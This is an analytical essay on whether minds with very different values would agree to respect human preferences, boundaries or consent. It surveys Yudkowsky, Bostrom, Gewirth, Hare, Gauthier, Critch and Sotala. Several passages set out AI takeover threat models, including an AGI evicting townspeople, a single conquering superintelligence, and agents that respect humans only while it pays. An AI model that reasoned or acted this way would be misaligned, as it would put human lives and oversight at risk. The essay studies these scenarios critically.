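# Could respect for others' preferences, consent or fairness carry human values into the future?

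## The argument that respect for others would bring human values back in

Human values are the many things people care about for their own sake, such as friendship, play, music, privacy, a particular stretch of coast or a particular person. Philosophers and researchers who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have long argued about what would happen to these values if a powerful agent with different aims shaped the future. Some expect almost all of them to vanish. Others are more hopeful. They argue that the agent would only need to respect the people who hold these values, even if it didn't share them, and that very different minds might agree on a principle as short as "give others what they want".

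### Fragile values

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, gave the best-known version of the worry in the January 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. Yudkowsky argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals in detail, along with the "metamorals" people use to judge and revise them.

The essay's main example is boredom, which Yudkowsky treats as a value, namely the desire not to do the same thing over and over. A mind that had nearly all human values but lacked this one would work out the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time, without making any mistake by the values it still had.

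Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent agent would not necessarily get bored as humans do, even though boredom is useful. An agent faces a trade-off, familiar in AI, between exploring new options and exploiting the best one found so far. It gains from exploring only while it expects to find something better. After that, it does best by its own goals to keep choosing the best option it has found, indefinitely. Humans also want novelty for its own sake, a quirk of evolution that efficient exploration does not reproduce.

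Yudkowsky's claim is narrower than its reputation suggests. He holds that more than one value is critical, not that every value is, and he would welcome a galactic civilization of strange beings whose pleasures no human could understand. The essay mostly states its thesis and illustrates it with some vivid cases. Yudkowsky says the full defence runs through three quarters of a blog's worth of posts.

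Later writers have made the idea more exact. *No easy eutopia* (2025) treats the value of the future as a product of many factors. If a future scores 1 on nine factors and 0.05 on a tenth, its average score is about 0.9, but the product is only 0.05. In *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines fragility as the claim that slightly different value systems lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimization. This can happen even when no value is missing. Both versions matter for the hopeful reply, because an agent that learns what people value from the people themselves is unlikely to leave a value out but could still get one slightly wrong.

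### Why intelligence does not fill the gap

The *orthogonality thesis* is the standard reason to doubt that a sufficiently intelligent agent would notice what its goals lacked. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) proposes that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and by intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. On that definition the thesis is hard to reject, because a good planner can plan how to count the grains of sand on Boracay as well as it can plan anything else. Bostrom allows for marginal exceptions, such as a mind too small to store a complicated goal, or one that urgently wants to be stupid and so would not stay intelligent for long.

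The thesis can also be true if there are moral facts. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to whatever will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a pinprick on a Wednesday. This may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. Likewise, an agent could miss moral truths that a fully rational being would grasp and still plan better than everyone else.

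*Orthogonality*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes birdlike aliens who feel deeply that a nest should hold a prime number of stones. A creature that pursues a different goal does not disagree with them about which nests are correct, so it has made no error that an argument could fix.

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes the claim that few combinations of intelligence and motive are impossible from the much stronger claim, suggested by the usual wording, that all combinations are about equally likely. Bostrom defends the weaker claim. He adds that deliberate effort might produce a superintelligence that values human welfare, though one that values only the digits of pi is probably easier to build. So the thesis implies that intelligence doesn't guarantee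 concern for people, but it doesn't show that powerful agents will be indifferent to them. The hopeful reply requires only that such agents could care about people.

### Thin principles and thick values

Since Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), philosophers have called concepts such as "good" and "wrong" thin, and concepts such as "courageous", "cruel" and "chaste" thick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that calling an act bad condemns it but describes almost nothing about it, while calling it selfish also reports that the agent put herself ahead of others. Thick concepts also often depend on a particular culture. "Noble" depends on an honour culture and "chaste" on a certain sexual morality, and a society may have neither.

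"Thin" and "thick" have a slightly different meaning here, closer to the political theorist Michael Walzer's use of them for whole moralities. A *thin principle* is a short, general rule about how to treat others that leaves open what is worth having. *Thick values* are the specific things people actually care about.

Thinness is what makes agreement plausible. Minds with no common history or biology will hardly converge on chastity or chamber music, but they might converge on something with very little content. The trouble is that the same lack of content seems to make the agreement worthless to anyone who cares about the music. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a 2026 essay on norms that alien civilizations and AIs might share, runs straight into this. It proposes a minimal set of five:

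- keep accurate beliefs;
- give some moral weight to every being that can be wronged;
- put the prevention of extreme suffering first;
- cooperate with peers;
- avoid irreversible steps.

The next question in the essay is whether a future that met all five norms would be worth living in. Friendship, challenge, novelty and skilled work are not on the list, and the essay calls what is missing the "Fun Remainder". The five norms are speculative, but any list this short would leave a similar remainder.

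Agreement between people today is weak evidence that they would still agree if they had much more power. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that people of very different outlooks all favour health, wealth and autonomy, largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that only satisfied preferences matter can fund the same hospital. But if they could remake lives completely, the first might aim for uniform bliss with almost no preferences left, and the two would then disagree.

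### How the detail gets back in

One of the five norms is to give weight to every being that can be wronged. This might mean weighing only each being's suffering, in which case a painless, silent world would satisfy the norm. It might also mean weighing what each being wants, and then a silent world would fall short if anyone wanted to hear a string quartet.

An agent with no taste for music, and no idea what it is for, could still provide it if its one rule were to give people what they want. If it found that some people longed to hear a quartet, it would build a hall, train or hire players, attend to the acoustics because the listeners care about them, and fill the seats. This is called *importing*, where detailed values enter an agent's aims because the agent refers to the people who hold them, without anyone having to list the values.

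The simplest version fits in one line. Let $u_i(x)$ measure how well an outcome $x$ satisfies the preferences of person $i$, and let $w_i$ be the weight the agent gives that person. The agent then ranks outcomes by

$$W(x) = \sum_i w_i\,u_i(x)$$

The rule is short because the $u_i$ contain all the detail about what people value. This is also the reply's strongest point against Yudkowsky, whose examples all leave one item out of a specification of human value. A rule that refers to people's own values has no list of items to leave out, and it covers values that nobody has thought to write down. Yudkowsky's shortlist, in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the qualities for which losing just one would eliminate most of the future's expected value. The reply relies on the assumption that something like sympathy can substitute for boredom. An agent that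 never tires of repetition, but cares about people who do, will keep supplying them with new things.

*In the Name of All That Needs Saving* calls such an agent cosmopolitan. It spends some of its resources on things it dislikes, just because someone else likes them. The essay distinguishes whom an agent grants a say from what the agent likes. In its worked example, the world contains two people, Alice and Bob, along with their house and two chickens. Alice thinks a human's say should weigh ten times a chicken's, so if she came to power, each human would start with 10/22 of all resources and each chicken with 1/22. The humans love the house and would each spend a tenth of their share on it, so, like the concert hall, it would receive resources without having a say, in this case 1/11 of the total.

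Ordinary decency works in a similar way. Carlsmith's essay *Being nicer than Clippy* (Clippy is an imaginary AI that wants only paperclips) describes niceness as a direct response to what others prefer. If some aliens do not want to die, that is in itself a reason not to kill them. A preference utilitarian, who aims solely at satisfying preferences, takes this to the extreme and tries to become "a conduit of everyone else". Carlsmith thinks this extreme is a mistake, in part because such an agent would serve sadists too. Carlsmith also does not claim that many kinds of agent would converge on niceness, so the reply has to add that claim.

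### The argument in five premises

At full strength, then, the reply runs as follows.

1. Minds with very different values come to agree on a thin principle of respect for others.
2. They act on it.
3. The principle, as they hold it, counts human beings.
4. They identify human preferences correctly.
5. Acting on those preferences yields a future that is good by human standards.

The sharpest objection is to premise 1. In Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), humans meet the drones of an alien ant queen and ask whether sentient life naturally respects other sentient life. "No", the drones reply, "that's a you thing". Soares likes vanilla ice cream, and also wants everyone to have ice cream that they enjoy. The second wish is broader, but it is just as much a fact about human psychology, and its breadth gives a mind that lacks it no reason to adopt it. That seems right, so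 nobody can take premise 1 for granted, though it could still be true. Other minds might have their own reasons to accept the principle, which *Why very different minds might agree on such a principle* examines.

Premise 2 is separate because an agent might accept that it ought to respect people and still not care much about doing so. Forethought makes the same distinction when it asks whether moral convergence would be "motivational" as well as widespread and accurate, though the thin reply requires agreement on one rule, while Forethought is asking about agreement on what makes a whole future good. The section *How narrow the target remains and how much concern is enough* covers how strong the motive has to be, including an exchange between Soares and the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

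In the formula, premise 3 means that $w_i$ is above zero for human beings, but the size of $w_i$ matters too. Bob has the same tastes as Alice but would give all four creatures an equal say. Under his rule, each chicken gets 11/40 of all resources and each human gets 8/40. *Whose preferences count* deals with rules of this kind.

Under premise 4, an agent has to work out what people want from what they say and do (see *Finding out what someone prefers*). It also has to allow for people wanting some things only because they are misinformed. *Correcting preferences for ignorance and error* covers attempts to do this, including Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI act on what humanity would want if people knew more and reflected more.

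Premise 5 can be questioned, even though it seems odd to say that people got what they wanted and the result was bad. People's wants conflict (*Fairness when preferences conflict*), and an agent with enough power could make people easier to please (*Changing people so that they are easier to satisfy*). Giving people what they want is also only one reading of respect. An agent might instead ask permission, or leave people able to act for themselves (*Preference satisfaction, consent and empowerment compared*).

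The reply works only if all five premises are true. If each premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are true is about 33 per cent. These numbers are only an illustration, and a future could also go well in some other way.

### Two replies that resemble it

People who are hopeful about powerful minds often have a different argument in mind, that intelligence brings good values with it. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* gives a version that depends on moral realism, the view that some things are objectively worth pursuing. In this version, a mind ten million times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and would change course. Bostrom uses the example of the Tuesday man to answer that a mind may plan superbly yet lack whatever faculty perceives such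 truths. Even a mind that saw the worth of pleasure might not keep the concert hall. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, expect that a machine built to maximize pleasure might fill its surroundings with tiny digital minds, each running one blissful loop. Seeing a moral truth would help preserve the detail of human values only if that truth referred to people and what they care about.

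*Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* makes two optimistic predictions. The first is that complex adaptive systems tend to end up cooperating, which would support premise 1. The second is that a superintelligence descended from today's language models will carry the deep structure of human values. If the second prediction were right, the agent would already have a taste for music, or something near it, and would have less need to acquire one from others.

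The other neighbouring reply is that engineers can install the principle. This reply doesn't need premise 1, because it no longer matters what unlike minds would agree on, and it replaces premise 2 with successful engineering. Soares, who thinks premise 1 is wishful, wants an AI that cares about people everywhere because somebody worked out how to make it care. The reply still needs premises 3 to 5, though, and Muehlhauser and Helm show how badly premise 5 can fail. They imagine a "Golem Genie" with unlimited power that takes its instructions literally, and they argue that a very powerful machine would resemble it. Suppose its instruction is to maximize the satisfaction of human desires. People's preferences are incoherent, so no possible world satisfies them, and one person's desires conflict with another's. Rewiring everybody to want nothing except to lie quietly on the ground would solve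 both problems, and would be easier than creating a utopia. Muehlhauser and Helm still think that preferences are the right place to start, but they recommend theories based on what people would want under ideal conditions, which makes the argument depend much more on premise 4.

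## Why very different minds might agree on such a principle

The drones in Soares's story had no wish to respect anyone, and learning that humans had such a wish gave them no reason to adopt it. A defender of premise 1 therefore has to start from something the drones already have, such as purposes, interests or the ability to predict others, and show that it leads to respect. Philosophers and AI researchers have tried four arguments: that a mind would contradict itself if it refused to respect others, that it would gain by cooperating with them, that it could work out which rules most civilizations would settle on, and that learning to predict others might lead it to care about them.

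### Gewirth's argument from agency

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth argued in *Reason and Morality* (1978) that any being that acts for purposes must, on pain of contradiction, grant rights to every other such being. It doesn't matter what the purposes are. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* gives the example of a burglar, who must think the burglary worth doing, since he bothers to do it. Slightly expanded, the argument in that article runs:

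1. I act for a purpose, so I regard that purpose as good, at least in the sense of worth achieving.
2. Whatever my purposes are, I need freedom and well-being to achieve them. They are necessary goods for me.
3. So I must have freedom and well-being.
4. So other people should not interfere with my having them.
5. So I have a right to them.
6. My ground for claiming this right is simply that I am an agent with purposes. Every other agent has the same ground, so every agent has the right.

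Freedom here means controlling one's behaviour through informed, unforced choice. Well-being covers life, health and shelter, protection from theft and broken promises, and things that extend what a person can do, such as education. Gewirth concluded that each agent must respect the rights to freedom and well-being of the people its actions affect, as well as its own. He called this the Principle of Generic Consistency.

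Step 6 looks sound, because if being an agent is enough to give me a right, every other agent has that right too. The problem is the earlier step from "I must have this" to "others should not interfere". In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, Gewirth defends that step by supposing that the agent denies having the right. The agent would then have to accept that others may take away its freedom and well-being, and therefore that it may go without them. This contradicts its belief that it must have them.

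Martin Golding objected that an amoralist can avoid Gewirth's contradiction by neither asserting nor denying any claim about rights. Gewirth agreed that this would be conclusive if an amoralist could do without the word "ought", but he thought no agent could. Suppose only one action will save an amoralist's life. The amoralist will think "I ought to do this". According to Gewirth, the amoralist must then think "I ought to be free to do this", and therefore "everyone else ought at least not to stop me".

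That last inference still seems wrong. "I ought to do this" means the agent has reason to do it given its own aims, and those aims give nobody else a reason to stand aside. A chess player who must castle to avoid losing ought to castle, but it doesn't follow that the opponent ought to leave the squares clear. The player can accept this and still try to win. Similarly, an agent can do everything in its power to keep its freedom while regarding other people as obstacles who owe it nothing.

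A computer check has located the gap more exactly. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, translated the argument into formal logic and had the proof assistant Isabelle verify it, which takes a laptop less than a second. The argument is valid, but only with premises that Gewirth had not stated. In simplified notation, one of them is

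$$\Diamond\varphi \;\rightarrow\; O\big(\varphi \mid \Box\,\mathrm{Good}(a,\varphi)\big)$$

Here $a$ is an agent, $\varphi$ is a state of affairs such as $a$'s being free, and $O(\varphi \mid \psi)$ means that $\varphi$ ought to be the case given $\psi$. So if $\varphi$ is possible and $a$ necessarily regards it as good, then it ought to be the case. The agent appears in "good for $a$" but not in the obligation, which applies to the world in general. A right follows in a few more steps, because Fuenmayor and Benzmüller define a right as an obligation that nobody interfere. They did not set out to defend Gewirth's theory, and an egoist can reject the premise.

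Even if premise 1 is true, premise 2, that the minds act on the principle, could still be false. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, hoped to use Gewirth's argument as a safety guarantee for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines at least as capable as people in all areas. No machine can square the circle with ruler and compass, whatever its goals and however it rewrites its own code. Kornai thought that, given a formal proof of the Principle of Generic Consistency, ethics could bind machines in the same way. But a machine that violates the principle, unlike one that tries to square the circle, may still get what it wanted, even if it contradicts itself. Kornai concedes that the pain of contradiction is mild and that agents live with it all the time.

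If the argument worked, it would protect a lot of people. Gewirth treats being an agent with purposes as all or nothing, so cleverer agents get no more rights than others. He also argues that an agent that bases its rights on a special trait, such as merit or race, would have to accept that it would have no rights without that trait. This would contradict the earlier steps, which have supposedly shown that every agent must claim rights. So a superintelligence could not reserve rights for superintelligences. But Gewirth accepts that people who have lost all capacity for agency, such as Karen Ann Quinlan, an American woman who lay unconscious for years, have much reduced rights. Kornai worries that a machine might not recognize any humans as agents, given how badly humans have kept to the principle.

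The principle also demands less than giving people what they want. A machine that followed it would not have to build the concert hall from the previous section, but it would have to leave people free to build one. It would also have to help those who could not secure freedom and well-being for themselves, if it could do so without giving up anything comparable, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The principle leaves out the detail of human values, which people would supply through what they did with their freedom.

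### Hare's argument from universal prescription

In *Freedom and Reason* (1963) and *Moral Thinking* (1981), the British philosopher R. M. Hare tried to derive respect for others' preferences directly from consistency. According to Hare, a moral "ought" is a universal prescription, meaning an instruction that applies to every case with the same general features, no matter who is in which position.

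One of Hare's examples is a driver who wants to park where somebody has left a bicycle. If the driver judges "I ought to move it", he also prescribes moving it in an imaginary case where he is the cyclist, with the cyclist's preferences. To do that sincerely, he has to understand what the cyclist wants. Hare then makes his boldest claim, that the driver can't fully know how much the cyclist minds without forming an equally strong wish about what should happen to him if he were the cyclist. The driver now has both wishes himself and can settle the conflict as he would any other between his own wishes. If parking matters to him at strength 5 and the cyclist minds at strength 2, he moves the bicycle. If there are three such cyclists, their wishes add up to 6 and he should park somewhere else.

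This is the sum $\sum_i w_i u_i(x)$ with equal weights, so Hare's argument comes closest of those here to the thin principle in the hopeful reply. It includes everything people want, and it covers any being with preferences, including animals, even if that being has no power.

But the claim about knowledge is doubtful. A torturer can know very well how much his victim wants him to stop, and may rely on that knowledge. Even if Hare is right, the driver's new wish concerns an imaginary case in which he is the cyclist. It affects the real cyclist only if the driver is willing to make a universal judgement. Hare granted that someone who makes no moral judgements at all is not inconsistent. He answered that amoralism is usually imprudent, and that even a parent who thought only of a child's own interests would raise the child to be moral.

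So Hare's argument, like Gewirth's, works only if the agent judges matters from a standpoint other than its own. Most people who argue about morality already do this, and both arguments have some force for them. The drones don't judge matters this way. Hare's fallback appeal to prudence might still persuade them, but it depends on how others can reward and punish them.

### Gauthier and mutual advantage

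In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier built a moral theory on prudence. His agents want only to satisfy their own preferences. They often face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. A *straightforward maximizer* always cheats. A *constrained maximizer* cooperates if it expects the other to cooperate too and expects to do at least as well as if nobody cooperated, and cheats otherwise.

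If everyone could see everyone else's disposition, constrained maximizers would cooperate with one another and shut the cheats out. Gauthier assumes more realistically that people can read each other only in part. Let an agent get 1 when it exploits someone, $c$ when both cooperate, $d$ when neither does and 0 when someone exploits it, with $1 > c > d > 0$. Let $r$ be the share of constrained maximizers in the population, $p$ the chance that two of them recognize each other and cooperate, and $q$ the chance that a cheat fools one of them. A constrained maximizer can then expect

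$$d + rp(c-d) - (1-r)qd$$

and a straightforward maximizer can expect

$$d + rq(1-d).$$

The constrained disposition pays when

$$\frac{p}{q} > \frac{1-d}{c-d} + \frac{(1-r)\,d}{r\,(c-d)}.$$

Suppose cooperation is worth 2/3, non-cooperation is worth 1/3, and half the population is constrained. The right-hand side is then 3. If constrained maximizers recognize each other 80 per cent of the time and cheats fool them 20 per cent of the time, the ratio is 4, and constraint yields about 0.43 compared with 0.40 for cheating. If cheats succeed 30 per cent of the time, the ratio drops below 3 and cheating yields slightly more. Agents with any preferences could follow this reasoning, so Gauthier doesn't have to assume that the drones are moral. Bargaining theory addresses how they would divide the gains (see *Fairness when preferences conflict*).

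Gauthier saw that his theory, which bases morality on mutual benefit, excludes those who have nothing to offer, including animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities. Many readers take this as a reason to reject the theory as an account of what is right. The hopeful reply instead uses it to predict what a very different mind would agree to, and finding the result repugnant is no evidence that the prediction is wrong.

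The prediction is bad for humans facing a much stronger agent. Gauthier's model treats the parties as roughly alike, but the agent can still put its own payoffs into the formula. If it can get most of what it wants without help, its payoff from non-cooperation, $d$, is close to $c$. Raising $d$ from 1/3 to 0.6, with the other numbers unchanged, moves the threshold from 3 to 15. With $p$ still at 80 per cent, constraint would be the better policy only if cheats succeeded about one time in twenty or less. Humans would probably also find such an agent hard to read, which would raise $q$.

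Gauthier does have a rule, adapted from John Locke, that helps the weak. It forbids agents to better their own position by making others worse off, so a slaveholder can't treat owning slaves as his starting point in negotiations. However, Gauthier's reason for accepting the rule is again the prospect of cooperation, so an agent that expects nothing from humans has no such reason to accept it.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, expect that AGIs will by default pursue goals that humans do not share, and that the resulting strategic competition could lead to catastrophic violence. They propose using the law, including rights for AI systems, to avoid this. Economics also offers some hope. By the principle of comparative advantage, a party that is better at everything can still gain by trading with a weaker one, since its time is better spent on what it does best. But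 the stronger party benefits from this arrangement only if the trade is worth more to it than the resources the weaker party lives on. If a town's land and electricity are worth more to an AGI than anything the townspeople can make or do, it profits more by evicting them than by trading with them.

Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, suggests a reason to spare even people who have nothing to trade. Under this principle, called "recurprocity", a superintelligent AI treats humans well in the hope that its own, more powerful successor will treat it the same way. Van Belle expresses high confidence in the principle but states that no empirical evidence supports it. Van Belle is equally confident that such an AI would put its own needs above those of humans. The AI's hope is also justified only if its successor cares how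 it behaved, and a successor that wants only paperclips has no reason to reward kindness to humans.

### Boundaries and consent among distant civilizations

Recurprocity depends on what some third party will think of how an agent treats the weak. In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), the AI researcher Andrew Critch includes civilizations across the universe among those third parties, even ones too far apart to exchange signals. Writers on decision theory have long discussed *acausal trade* between such civilizations, in which each does something the other values because it has worked out that the other would reason in the same way. Critch thinks that general norms matter more than such one-to-one bargains, since many civilizations could arrive at the same norms just by thinking.

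Critch's main candidates are norms about boundaries. A boundary is an approximate causal separation between two regions of physical or abstract space, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence, a computer firewall or a national border. Respecting a boundary means approaching only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. (What counts as consent is a difficult question, which the next section discusses.) A norm against entering someone's home without permission seems deeper than a norm about keeping up with fashion, and Critch thinks this is because the first protects a boundary. Boundaries are fundamental to the existence of moral beings, so many kinds of beings could agree to respect them. Critch suggests that even aliens should get our consent before they visit Earth.

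It may seem that agreement without communication would never get started, with each civilization waiting to see whether the others will keep the norm. Critch's answer uses a short result in logic called Payor's lemma. Let $x$ be "every civilization keeps the norm", and let $\Box x$ mean that $x$ is provable. Suppose each civilization commits itself to keeping the norm if it can prove that a proof of $x$ would be enough to make $x$ true. Together these commitments give $\Box(\Box x \rightarrow x) \rightarrow x$. The rest follows in five lines:

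1. $x \rightarrow (\Box x \rightarrow x)$, which is a truth of logic.
2. $\Box x \rightarrow \Box(\Box x \rightarrow x)$, because anything that provably follows from a provable claim is itself provable.
3. $\Box x \rightarrow x$, from line 2 and the commitments.
4. $\Box(\Box x \rightarrow x)$, because lines 1 to 3 prove line 3.
5. $x$, from line 4 and the commitments.

So every civilization keeps the norm, with no infinite regress. But this result depends on the commitments, and the lemma gives no reason to make them. It would apply equally well to an arbitrary norm, such as one about hats.

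*Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms* looks to ordinary repeated games for a reason very different minds might agree on such a principle. Some poker players practise "angle shooting", for example by pretending to match a bet without putting in the full amount, to see how the others react. If they get away with it, honest players leave for another table. The cheats end up playing one another, and tables where people keep to the rules do better. This is a plausible account of poker, but it depends on honest players being able to leave, which humans sharing a planet with a far stronger agent could not do.

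In a review of *Acausal normalcy*, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy agreed with parts of it but doubted most of the claims that the hopeful reply would need. She argued that moral philosophy carries biases from human history, and that norms across the universe may depend on circumstances nobody on Earth knows about. For example, most civilizations might hate logarithmic spirals for a reason we can't guess. She found it somewhat plausible that boundaries are central, but saw little mathematics to support the idea. On the logic, she said that searching for proofs is intractable in practice, and that researchers don't know how to extend such results far beyond toy versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

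Kosoy's other objections are about who benefits from the norm. The usual reason to be nice to others is that they will be nice in return, but agents with less to fear from others have less reason to care about this. It is also unclear who counts as "others". Humans may not be advanced enough, or they may have disqualified themselves by the way they treat animals, so that norm-following civilizations could treat them as cheats. The second possibility is worrying because an agent could follow the norm exactly and still do as it liked with humans.

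### Critch's "Schelling goodness"

Critch returned to the subject in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), which gives a more careful account of what civilizations would be agreeing on. The name comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate without talking. Two people who have to meet in Paris tomorrow, and have not agreed on a place or time, will probably both try the Eiffel Tower at noon. Each only needs to expect the other to choose it, whether or not they like the tower.

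Critch puts moral questions in the same form. The Schelling answer to a question such as "Is stealing good or bad?" is the one that most members of a population would give if they all knew that everyone was trying to give the most common answer. Something is Schelling-good in the cosmic sense if "good" would be the Schelling answer across all kinds of successful civilization. Critch stresses that calling something Schelling-good is different from calling it good.

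The essay's worked example is stealing, which Critch defines as crossing the resource boundaries of a being capable of coordination, without permission, in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who controls what. The argument that stealing is bad is short. Any organized group has plans that depend on resources staying where the planners expect them. The argument that stealing is good needs a contrived society that somehow flourishes even though every part of it must guard its supplies against every other part. Any intelligent being could notice this difference and expect others to notice it too, so "bad" becomes the obvious answer to converge on. On this view, stealing counts against a plan, but a good enough reason could still outweigh it.

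One commenter suggested that a civilization that forbids theft at home but robs its neighbours would split the question in two and answer "good" for theft from outsiders. Critch replies that the argument applies again one level up, because groups belong to larger systems that theft would damage. The robbers could understand this and give the correct Schelling answer even if they didn't intend to act on it.

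Recognizing a norm, endorsing it and following it are three different things. Critch recalls communities where anyone surveyed would have said that sex before marriage was bad, confident that their answer would match everyone else's, although most people there were having it. Similarly, an agent could recognize that most civilizations would call theft bad and still steal, whether or not it publicly endorsed the norm itself.

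The distinction matters a great deal for the hopeful reply, since some of the Schelling answers Critch lists come very close to a thin principle. They include that it is good for AIs and humans to treat each other with respect and kindness, and good to prefer bargaining and consent to unilateral seizure. Critch leaves out the detailed arguments, reasoning that readers will be more reassured if they can derive them independently. But even if all the answers are right, they show only that minds would recognize the principle. Premise 1 requires them to hold it, and premise 2 requires them to act on it. Critch does give reasons for following the norms, chiefly that an agent gains potential partners and avoids the harm of hostile relations. These are Gauthier's reasons applied to a larger set of partners, and they too weaken as an agent comes to need partners less.

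Critch warns in the 2026 essay that Schelling morality does not automatically control humans and "won't necessarily control AIs, either". In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch also strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey such norms, and says the essay does not offer a full solution to AI safety.

Some readers doubted that very different minds would even recognize stealing as bad. The computer scientist Wei Dai pointed out in the comments that people who program with AI agents routinely shut them down and take back their resources. He described a civilization of countless such agents, all serving one central superintelligence that has taken over its planet by conquest or the threat of it. Asking permission would waste resources, so this civilization might think stealing is good, or the issue might never come up. Critch answered partly by asking where the boundaries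 lie. If the larger system constantly takes what its parts produce, perhaps only the larger system is an agent, and it can't steal from itself. That may save the definition, but Wei Dai's example is still awkward, because a single AI that had taken over the Earth would be such a civilization. It would have little experience of living among equals, which is what makes the case against theft so easy to see.

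A commenter who had lived in Paris for most of their life raised a smaller doubt. They first thought of meeting in the square in front of Notre-Dame, and when they asked Google's Gemini, it chose the Eiffel Tower in English and Notre-Dame in French. Focal points depend on who is looking for them, and nobody has a sample of alien civilizations. Critch defends the argument by saying that it is based on what any civilization needs to function, so it does not require guesses about alien tastes. This seems more convincing for a norm against theft within a society than for a norm of kindness between societies of very unequal strength.

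Another commenter raised that inequality and proposed that it is Schelling-good to exploit sentient beings who have no power. Critch disagreed, arguing that most beings would favour a norm of mercy because they would like some insurance in case they become powerless one day. Critch was less sure of this than of the answer on stealing, and had only "some hope" that many civilizations actually follow such a norm. An agent that has permanently secured its position would have little reason to want such insurance, because it doesn't expect to become powerless.

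### Sotala on modelling other minds

Gauthier's and Critch's agents keep the goals they started with and find reasons to restrain themselves. In *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* (2023), the writer Kaj Sotala suggests that dealing with others could change what an agent wants. Sotala has a friend who collected ball-jointed dolls. Sotala doesn't care about dolls, but enjoys the thought of the friend finding a new one. According to the hypothesis, Sotala's mind simulates the friend, predicts her pleasure and finds that prediction rewarding. This is importing on a small scale, since dolls come to matter to Sotala because they matter to the friend.

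Sotala argues that most of the machinery for this is needed for any kind of cooperation. Two people carrying a table across a room will usually each take the nearer end without a word, because each can predict what they would agree on if they discussed it. A mind that can do this with humans already has a working model of what humans want. To care about them, it needs only "a bit of an extra component" that makes it value their getting it. Infants show something like this desire very early, and animals in training start trying to work out what the trainer intends. If Sotala is right, an AI that is good at following instructions has most of what it needs for kindness. (Paul Christiano's related claim, that slight kindness may be common among minds, comes up in *How narrow the target remains and how much concern is enough*.)

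Sotala's own variation on the table example shows that people can coordinate without fairness or goodwill. If one carrier is a despot and the other a servant, they coordinate just as smoothly, but the despot takes the nearer end and the servant walks further. The servant predicts the despot's wishes to avoid punishment, the despot predicts what the servant will do, and they may hate each other.

Predicting someone's preferences more accurately can even leave that person worse off. *Respect for Boundaries* borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett about the sale of a used computer. The seller hopes for $500 to $800, the buyer would pay $400 to $600, and they might normally settle on $550. But a buyer who can tell from the seller's face that the offer is welcome will push the price down.

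One commenter on *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* called the extra component, which would make an AI value what it understands, "the rub". Nobody has said exactly what it is, how it works, or whether it would hold up in unfamiliar situations. The commenter added that the same argument would apply to almost any goal. For example, an advanced AI will understand the idea of not killing everyone, so by this reasoning it needs only one more small component to value that. Sotala replied that training is more likely to produce an AI that values simulating preferences, because that has a simpler and more natural description than a specific concept like not killing everyone. But Sotala did not know which design and rewards would bring this about.

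Soares has argued that humans probably model other people with the same machinery they use to model themselves, which would explain why the thought of someone else's pain can hurt. Sotala accepts this, but answers that language models can simulate people fairly well with a very different architecture. This shows that a mind can understand humans without being built like one, but it also weakens the case for kindness, because it suggests that a mind can have the understanding without the shared machinery that makes others' pain unpleasant. Hare faced much the same difficulty. He held that nobody could fully know another's preference without coming to share it in some form, yet the despot and the buyer seem to know others' preferences without sharing them. Sotala makes the more modest claim that caring is a short step from understanding, which experiments could in principle test.

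If an AI did take that step, Sotala expects the drive to attach to actual people or animals that the AI has a model of. It might attach to very few of them, as an infant first attaches to its parents, and the AI might then impose the wishes of one person or small group on everybody else. Another commenter feared the opposite, that an AI with a general concern for others would decide that insects matter as much as humans.

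### Which arguments are compatible with the orthogonality thesis

Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Gauthier's theory is compatible with this, because it takes an agent's preferences as given and concerns what would serve them. An agent that wants only paperclips could keep its bargains because doing so gets it more paperclips. Critch's norms are compatible for the same reason, and an agent can recognize a norm whatever its goals. But in both cases the agent respects others only as a means to something else, and it can stop once it has nothing to gain or fear from them.

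Sotala's hypothesis is also compatible with the thesis, which leaves open how often training would produce uncaring minds. If Sotala is right, the agent would value concern for others for its own sake, and that concern would not have to fade as the agent grew more powerful. But it would depend on how the agent came to be, so minds with other origins might never share it.

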